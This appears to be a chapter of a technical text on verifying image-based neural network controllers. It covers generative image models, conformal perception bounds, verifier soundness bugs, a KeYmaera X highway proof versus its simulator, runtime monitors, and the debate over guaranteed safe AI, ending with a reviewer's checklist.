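In nearly all the examples so far, the controller received the state as a short list of numbers. A controller that steers by camera receives an image instead, so the loop contains one more function, the camera, which turns the state into pixel values. A safety proof needs a model of this function too, but no formula for it exists, because the image also depends on the light, the weather and the marks on the road.

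Dividing the range of possible images into cells is infeasible, even for small images. The taxiing aircraft mentioned earlier uses images of only 8 × 16 pixels, but splitting each pixel's range in two would give 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Nearly all of them would contain images that look nothing like a runway, and excluding those cells would require defining a runway in terms of pixel values.

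### Generating images from the state

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, train a second network, G, to produce the images. This generator takes the state s and a few extra numbers z, called latent variables, which stand for everything else that affects the image. Joining it to the controller gives

u = π(G(s, z)),

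which has only s and z as inputs. A verifier can then divide the state space into cells as before, and let z take any value in its range.

The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains it together with a second network. The second network learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real.

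The taxiing aircraft's state is its distance from the centerline and its heading error. A network estimates both from the image, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. Katz and colleagues took 10,000 training images from a flight simulator, all along the same 200 meters of runway. They first trained a convolutional generator, then a plain ReLU network with four layers of 256 neurons to imitate it, because most verifiers needed that simpler form. The two latent variables originally ranged from −1 to 1, but images near the ends of this range often contained artifacts, so the proof covers only −0.8 to 0.8.

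Dividing each state variable into 128 intervals gave 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all the cell's states and all permitted z, and the equations of motion then gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. They also computed reachable sets for heading errors of up to 10 degrees. These sets shrank to a small region near the centerline within 16 seconds and then stopped changing, so the aircraft remains there.

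### Composition and unrolling

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, identify two reasons why the sets in this method are too large. The method bounds the steering angle separately from the state, which loses the relation between them. It also rounds the reachable set out to whole cells after every step.

Composition addresses the first problem by analyzing the generator, the controller and the equations of motion together. α,β-CROWN could not do this for the aircraft because its first bounds on the steering angle were so loose that the tangent in the equations of motion could be infinite. Cai and colleagues instead used nnenum, which can compute a ReLU network's exact output set, and linearized the equations of motion, bounding the linearization error.

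Unrolling addresses the second problem by treating several control steps as one large network, so rounding happens less often. Each extra step adds another copy of the networks and another set of latent variables. The table shows the results for the aircraft.

| | Original method | Composition | Composition with two steps unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reached from one cell in two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
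| Cells in the final reachable set | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Computing time (hours) | not reported | 51 | 3,955 |

Cai and colleagues also analyzed the braking system mentioned earlier, in which a car must stop for a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance and the speed, and the controller acts 20 times a second on images of 32 × 32 pixels. In simulations, collisions occurred from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. Composition without unrolling could not prove any of the other cells safe, even for a car almost 60 meters away that was barely moving. At 0.3 meters per second, a car covers 1.5 centimeters in one step, but rounding extends its reachable set into the next cell, which is 60 centimeters wide. This happens at every step, so the computed set reaches the obstacle after about 100 steps, or five seconds.

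Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe. Unrolling three proved 2,669 safe but left more than a third of the grid undecided. As in the continuous-time study of the taxiing aircraft, a controller that acted less often was easier to verify. The share of undecided cells was 7.4% at 10 actions a second and 3.5% at five, although slightly more cells were unsafe at five.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) settled all 10,000 cells of the 20-per-second version, proving 6,536 safe and finding collisions from the other 3,464. It followed each starting cell's reachable set without rounding it back to the grid and also worked backwards from the collision states, as in FABRIC. The backward analysis settled 3,774 cells, while unrolling settled only three. This suggests that rounding was the main obstacle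 and that unrolling takes a lot of computation to reduce it. The analysis took 1,043 hours on graphics cards, nearly three times as long as the three-step method.

### What the latent variables cover

A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so it is hard to say what weather or lighting a given range of their values includes. The range can also be very narrow. Cai and colleagues describe the braking generator's four latent variables as draws from a standard normal distribution, but their proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01. The probability that all four draws fall in that range is about four in a billion. The braking proofs, including the complete one from 2026, therefore probably cover only a small part of the variation this generator can produce.

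*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables, so each state gives exactly one image. It also trains the generator so that the controller responds to a generated image much as it does to the real one. On four simulated tasks, the bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But the model leaves out all variation in light and weather.

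Even without latent variables, the image part of the loop caused 67 to 78% of the excess width of the reachable sets on average. Geng and colleagues therefore split cells along the variable that most changes the controller's actions over the whole trajectory. For a cart balancing a pole, this was often the cart's speed, which the current image does not show but which affects later images. With this rule, 8% of the starting set remained undecided, compared with 22% when they split cells along every variable.

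Akinwande and colleagues keep a latent variable but give it a physical meaning, which in a color version of the braking system is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The proof lets the sun's height change at every step, which is more variation than a real drive would have, but it does not cover rain or a different street. After 550 hours of computing, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions starting from 3,498 others. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 cells were still unanalyzed.

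To get this result, they replaced the benchmark's perception network, which uses the attention layers found in transformers, with a smaller convolutional one. The original estimates distances more than twice as accurately, but in a test of about ten hours, they could prove only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 with the replacement.

### The missing closeness query

For a generator, the closeness requirement would be that for every state s and every condition of the surroundings e, there is a permitted z with

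‖camera(s, e) − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

A solver cannot check this requirement because the camera function has no formula and nobody can list all the possible conditions e. Even if it held, the safety proof would have to let every pixel vary by ε, which could make the bounds much looser.

Katz and colleagues measure closeness on the training images instead. For each one, an optimizer searches for the most similar image that the generator can produce. This helped them reject a generator that left out large parts of the dashed centerline. But the test covers only finitely many images, and the generator was trained on them. Akinwande and colleagues test more fairly by using separate images, but these also come from a simulator. They state that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera.

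### Perception error that depends on the state

The proof can avoid images if the controller estimates a few physical quantities from the image and then acts on the estimates. Each estimate equals the true value plus an error, so a verifier needs only a bound on the error. Conformal prediction can provide a bound that holds with a stated probability.

Perception errors often depend on where the system is. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) introduced separate bounds on these errors for different regions of the state space. In December 2025, Geng, Waite and colleagues developed the method further in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*.

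Suppose the controller in the running example receives an estimate of x that may be wrong by up to 0.1. From anywhere in X, the real system's next state then lies in [0.08, 0.5]. Now suppose the error can reach 0.1 only when x is at least 0.6, and is at most 0.02 elsewhere. When x is at least 0.6, the estimate is at least 0.5, so the controller does nothing and the error has no effect. The next state therefore lies in [0.115, 0.5], close to the range of [0.125, 0.5] for perfect estimates.

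The method has five steps:

1. Record trajectories of the loop, including the true state and the estimate at every step.
2. Use some of the trajectories to choose the regions.
3. In each region, score every other trajectory that visits it by its largest error there.
4. Choose a failure rate for each region so that the rates add up to the overall rate α, and compute the conformal threshold for each region.
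5. Compute reachable sets from the known equations of motion, using each region's threshold as the limit on the error.

The chance that a new trajectory exceeds any of the thresholds is at most the sum of the failure rates, which is α. With more regions, the thresholds can follow the errors more closely, but each region then needs a stricter threshold. If seven regions split a total failure rate of 5% equally, each region needs at least 139 trajectories that visit it, because with fewer its threshold is infinite.

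Geng and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to gain speed on one hill to climb another. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. The table compares their thresholds, using equal failure rates, with the best result from an earlier method whose thresholds vary over time. The total width is the sum over 90 steps.

| Thresholds | Total width of reachable sets | Test trajectories within thresholds | Time (hours) |
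|---|---|---|---|
| Varying over time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 |
| Two regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 |
| Four regions | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107 |
| Seven regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 |

Seven regions reduced the total width by about a fifth but took five times as long. When a reachable set overlaps several regions, the verifier has to follow each part separately. On a model racing car with a laser scanner instead of a camera, the best result was only 0.5% smaller than with time-based thresholds, but the verified distance from the walls increased by about a centimeter.

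Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only if new trajectories are generated in the same way as the calibration data, including under the same image conditions. For example, calibration on blurred images does not cover glare or darkness. Step 1 also requires a separate way to measure the true state.

### Replacing the image controller with simpler ones

Some image controllers output an action directly, without a state estimate that engineers can compare with the true state. For these controllers, *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) trains several small networks that imitate the image controller but take the state as input, each covering one part of the starting set. The method uses the tool POLAR to compute reachable sets for these networks, then enlarges the sets to account for the difference between the networks and the image controller.

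To measure the difference, Geng and colleagues ran both controllers from 60 random starting states in each region and recorded the largest distance between the two trajectories at any step. For 95% coverage, conformal prediction uses the 58th smallest of the 60 distances. They also tried measuring the difference between the two controllers' actions and widening the stand-in's output by that amount.

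For a pendulum, the trajectory-based method with four stand-ins verified 79% of the cells that simulations had found safe, and 47% with one stand-in. The action-based method verified 41% with four stand-ins and 6% with one. Across three tasks, at least 96% of the cells that the trajectory-based method verified were also safe in simulation.

This calibration is too weak to support the theorem in *Bridging Dimensions*, which states that, with 95% probability, the enlarged sets contain every state the image-controlled system can reach. Conformal prediction covers only the trajectory from one random starting state, so the enlarged sets can miss states that the system reaches from a small share of the starting set.

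The method also assumes that each state always produces the same image. When Geng and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the pendulum's state before generating the image, the share of safe cells they could verify fell from 79% to 53%.

### Coverage and changes to the controller

The choice between these approaches also depends on how often engineers expect to retrain the controller.

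| Approach | What the guarantee covers | What remains to be tested | After retraining the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | Every image the generator can produce from the permitted inputs | Whether real images are close enough to the generated ones | Repeat the proof, and retrain the generator if its training used the old controller |
| Perception error by region | A new trajectory, with the stated probability | Whether conditions in use match those during calibration | Record new trajectories and repeat the proof |
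| State-based stand-ins | A trajectory from a random starting state, with the stated probability | The remaining starting states, and whether conditions match | Train new stand-ins, measure the difference again and repeat the proof |

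## Checking whether a claimed guarantee holds

The theorem about stand-ins for image controllers was stronger than its calibration could support, and a reviewer could have found this without rerunning any experiment. Reviewers can find many weaknesses in a result labeled "verified" the same way, by reading what the proof covers and where its numbers come from. Errors in the verifier or in the formula for f are harder to find.

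### Gaps in the certified region

Uncertified cells show up as a coverage figure below 100%, or as results marked "unknown" or "timeout". The percentage is a poor measure of risk. If a verifier certified the running example's error bound everywhere except on [0.17, 0.18], coverage would be 99% of X. But the state settles near 0.177 from every starting point, so the loop would spend nearly all its time in the uncertified 1%. A reviewer should ask for a list of the uncertified cells and a proof that the loop never enters them.

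Trajectories can also leave X, and the error bound does not apply outside it. Warning signs are a report that states ε for X and never mentions X again, or a plot in which the reachable sets cross the edge of X. The reviewer should ask for a proof of containment that accounts for the surrogate's error and covers the time between control updates.

An error bound can be valid but too large for the safety margin. This is easy to miss when a report proves safety for the surrogate alone and gives ε in a separate table. The safety proof and the proof of the error bound must use the same ε, in the same norm and units. Engineers often scale data before training, so an error of 0.01 in a speed divided by 40 meters per second is an error of 0.4 meters per second. The reviewer should ask how much margin remains after the safety proof adds ε at every step.

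### Constants and calibration data

If a Lipschitz constant or noise limit is described as "estimated", the result may be a test rather than a proof. The reviewer should ask how each constant was derived and how much it could increase before the proof fails. For the electric motor discussed earlier, the stability test fails if the Lipschitz constant exceeds 2.5, and the motor's printed equations give about 2.7.

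For conformal guarantees, the reviewer should ask whether the engineers changed the controller after collecting the calibration data and, if so, how they accounted for the change.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, has documented many wrong answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of 13 tools had at least one incorrect result. Tools could attempt up to 3,373 problems in the main track. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150.

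| Tool | Problems solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column includes reported violations without a valid counterexample as well as false proofs. Agate's developer says that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The column may also omit some false proofs, because the organizers can usually recognize one only if another tool finds a counterexample.

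A tool can give a correct answer without proving it. SobolBox samples the network, searches for its extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of them violates it. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 204 of these answers, yet the table lists only two incorrect results for it. NNV and its successor n2v had no incorrect results, but they also have methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. A reviewer therefore needs to know which mode of a tool produced the result.

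*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested verifiers on problems with known answers. The researchers trained 26 small networks to give wrong outputs at chosen inputs and correct outputs nearby, which planted 206 counterexamples that strong automated searches could not find. If a verifier reports that a property holds despite a planted counterexample, the verifier must contain a bug.

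α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten such properties of two networks with average-pooling layers, which average neighboring values. Both tools used the same library for their bounds. It assumed that the averaging window always moves by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when this was not true. The developers have since fixed the bug. Two verifiers that agree are therefore weak evidence if they share code.

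The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of 29 of 30 false properties on three networks, one with tanh neurons and two vision transformers. It had also reported success on every problem in a vision-transformer benchmark at that year's VNN-COMP, but that result was unsound. Its developers suspect a problem with an external optimizer. No tool gave a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks, which is reassuring because most controllers and surrogates are networks of this type.

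A reviewer should ask for the tool's version, settings and log files, and for a second run with a verifier that shares no code with the first. Engineers can also run the same version of the tool on problems that have known counterexamples and use the same types of layer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a set of such problems.

### Tolerances and rounding

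Verifiers usually prove statements about real numbers, but computers round their results. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) describes large soundness bugs as rare but says that few or none of the tools were sound once rounding was considered. PyRAT's developers now say that their tool is sound under rounding when it runs on a CPU. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that bounds valid in exact arithmetic need not hold for the network as it actually runs.

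Tolerances can also produce spurious counterexamples, as with dReal. Under earlier VNN-COMP rules, a property could have both an accepted proof and an accepted counterexample that was valid only within a tolerance. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the input conditions exactly, and one that meets the output conditions only within a tolerance cannot overturn another tool's proof.

A property that holds by only a very small margin is a warning sign. A reviewer should compare the smallest margin over all cells with the solver's tolerance and the size of the rounding errors. For a small network with ordinary weights, a margin of 0.01 is probably ample, while a margin of 0.000001 needs a separate analysis.

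Verifying the program code that runs the network would address rounding directly, but the tools are not ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested six software verifiers on 912 problems, and most results were inconclusive. CBMC reported 121 violations that did not exist, and PeSCo labeled 10 unsafe programs as safe.

### Proofs that a second program can check

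A verifier can also write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates that store numbers as fractions, which a checker can process without rounding.

For example, suppose a verifier claims that the surrogate loop without disturbance never goes below 0.125 when x ≤ 0.5. The loop is then 0.25 − 0.25x, so a counterexample would need both

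x ≤ 0.5 and 0.25 − 0.25x < 0.125.

The certificate consists of the multipliers 1/4 and 1. Multiplying the first inequality by 1/4 and adding the second gives 0.25 < 0.25, which is impossible. The checker only has to multiply and add, so nobody needs to trust the program that found the multipliers.

Real proofs contain many such steps. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removed unnecessary ones, making proofs 37 to 82% smaller. This cut checking time by 30 to 88% but added 7 to 20% to verification time.

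Checkable proofs have long been standard for solvers of purely logical problems, but *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as still at an early stage for neural networks. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, reports should at least say when a full proof is missing. *Vancomycert*, for example, states that its toolchain produces no full certificate and that a solver bug could invalidate its result.

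### A highway proof and a simulator that did not match it

A checked proof is still only as reliable as its formula for f. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a car whose neural controller chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. The task came from a public case study that supplied a written specification and a simulator, highway-env.

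They modeled two cars in a single lane and used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. When the controlled car is behind, the proof requires that at the start

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + ℓ < x₂ + v₂²/(2B),

where x₁ and v₁ are the position and speed of the controlled car, x₂ and v₂ those of the car in front, and ℓ is the length of a car. The controlled car can always brake with at least b, and the other car with at most B. The condition means that both cars could brake to a stop without touching.

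Prebet and colleagues proved that a controller that follows certain rules never causes a collision between the two cars, however long the trip lasts. The rules always allow braking. For example, if two 5-meter cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, with b = 4, B = 5 and at most one second between decisions, the starting condition requires x₂ − x₁ to be more than 15 meters. Holding the speed requires more than 35 meters, and accelerating at 4 meters per second squared requires more than 59.

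*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to extend such a proof to a particular network. A network verifier searches the states covered by the proof for one where the network breaks the rules. If no such state exists, the network is safe for unlimited time in the modeled world.

The simulator differed from the specification in several ways:

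- The action "brake" lowered a target speed and did not always slow the car. At 10 meters per second with a target of 20, "braking" set the target to 15, and the car sped up.
- The cars in front followed a model designed for studying traffic jams and almost never braked hard.
- The controlled car always had its full braking power, while the specification allowed less.
- The simulator moved the cars in Euler steps, while the proof assumed continuous motion.

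Prebet and colleagues corrected the actions, trained a new network and reported no crashes in 1,000 ordinary simulations. The verifier then found 14,917 regions of states where the network broke the rules. With the simulator's usual traffic, simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented. The ordinary simulations probably missed these crashes because they started from only a small part of the permitted states. When the car in front made an emergency stop, the car controlled by the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs.

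A second, smaller network trained with more emergency braking had no crashes in 1,000 runs with emergency stops, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations from these regions produced thousands of crashes. In 221 of these cases, the car crashed even if it braked at once, which the proof rules out. The simulation's Euler steps caused these 221 crashes, which disappeared with smaller steps. If each step uses the speed at its start, a car braking from 20 meters per second travels a meter too far at 10 steps per second and 10 centimeters too far at 100.

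A reviewer can look for mismatches between the formula used in the proof and the system it describes by replaying recorded trajectories through the formula. The reviewer can also check whether each action has the same effect in the formula, the simulator and the machine, and whether the tests included the worst behavior the formula allows.

### Monitoring the loop while it runs

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the proof's conditions while the system operates. ModelPlex, the method used in the highway study, derives the monitor's formula from the model. A controller monitor checks whether the chosen action follows the rules, and a model monitor checks whether the system has moved in a way the model allows.

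Prebet and colleagues tried two responses to a forbidden action. The first replaces it with braking, and the second, called a shield, replaces it with the network's next most likely allowed action. The table gives the share of runs with a crash and the average reward, which measures driving performance.

| Traffic in front | Network alone | With braking as fallback | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
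| Simulator's usual cars | 0%, 17.63 | 0%, 16.72 | 0%, 17.63 |
| Emergency stop | 99.6%, 5.44 | 0%, 16.47 | 0%, 16.47 |

The shield was meant to work only while the model monitor found no mismatch. Early tests showed that the simulator departed from the model so often that the shield would have been off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore reduced the monitor to checking that the state was still covered by the proof. They also loosened its speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside them. These changes kept the shield working, but the proof no longer fully covers what happens in the simulator. The 1,000 runs without a crash are test evidence, and they are consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 0.3%.

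For a loop with a surrogate, a simple model monitor checks at every step whether

|x_{t+1} − N(x_t) − π(x_t)| ≤ ε.

Suppose the true system in the running example were x′ = 0.6x² + u instead of x²/2 + u. From x = 1 the state would go to 0.6, while the surrogate predicts 0.5. The difference of 0.1 exceeds 0.03125, so the monitor would raise an alarm. Near the new equilibrium, at about 0.18, the difference is only 0.026 and the monitor would not raise an alarm, which is acceptable because the proof needs only the error bound, not the exact formula.

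A monitor raises its alarm after the state has moved, so it protects the system only if a fallback is still safe at that point. The fallback needs its own proof, which can't rely on the model that has just failed.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to advanced AI. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. One proposed use is a DNA synthesizer with a proof that the risk from the sequences it makes stays below a set limit.

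Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification will not give strong guarantees about the physical world in the near term. Proofs apply to symbols, and models of the physical world are only rough approximations. Engineers formally verified the computer system that helped land a Mars rover, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. To prove that a DNA sequence is safe, a model would have to predict how a new virus affects a human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson adds that a proof does not show that a buyer's machine is the one the proof describes.

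Proponents reply that guarantees do not require a fully accurate model, and they cite cryptography and aircraft controllers as examples. Operators can watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch the AI to a safe mode. Proponents also say engineers can design systems to be easy to verify.

The proofs certified so far support Dickson on scale. The control problems in one VNN-COMP benchmark have two to six state variables. The quadrotor in the closed-loop competition has 12, but its equations are short and known. Certifying a small network against a large model of the Lorenz system, which has three state variables, took 89 hours. If each further variable multiplied the work by a hundred, ten variables would take about a trillion years on the same machine. Symbolic proofs avoid this growth, and KeYmaera X needed about three minutes of computing for the highway proofs. But people first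 had to find the rules and invariants, and those proofs cover two cars in one lane.

The proponents have the better argument on accuracy. A proof with an error bound covers every system within ε of the model, so the model doesn't have to be exact. But it is still uncertain whether the real machine is within ε, and the evidence for that comes from measurements. Monitoring can check this during use if sensors can measure the relevant quantities and a safe fallback exists. A car can usually brake, for example, but it is hard to see an equivalent fallback once someone has released a virus.

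AI may speed up the proving. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second in VNN-COMP 2026 with no incorrect results. But Dickson's main objection concerns the model of the world, which a faster verifier does not make more accurate.

### Checklist for a reviewer

| Check | What the report should provide |
|---|---|
| Scope | The exact controller version, starting states, time span and safety property |
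| Coverage | Proof for every cell, or proof that the loop never enters the remaining ones |
| Containment | Proof that the state stays in X, including between control updates |
| Error bound | The same ε, norm and units in both proofs, and the margin left after adding ε at every step |
| Time steps | A proof for continuous motion, or a bound on the discretization error |
| Constants | A derivation of each one, and the value at which the proof would fail |
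| Statistical guarantees | The probability, what it applies to, and calibration data from this controller under the same conditions |
| Verifier | Tool, version, settings and logs, with confirmation that the mode used gives proofs |
| Independent check | A certificate, or a second verifier that shares no code with the first |
| Rounding | The smallest margin over all cells, compared with tolerances and rounding errors |
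| Formula for f | A comparison with recorded trajectories, including worst-case behavior |
| Monitoring | What triggers an alarm, how often this happened in tests, and why the fallback is safe from there |
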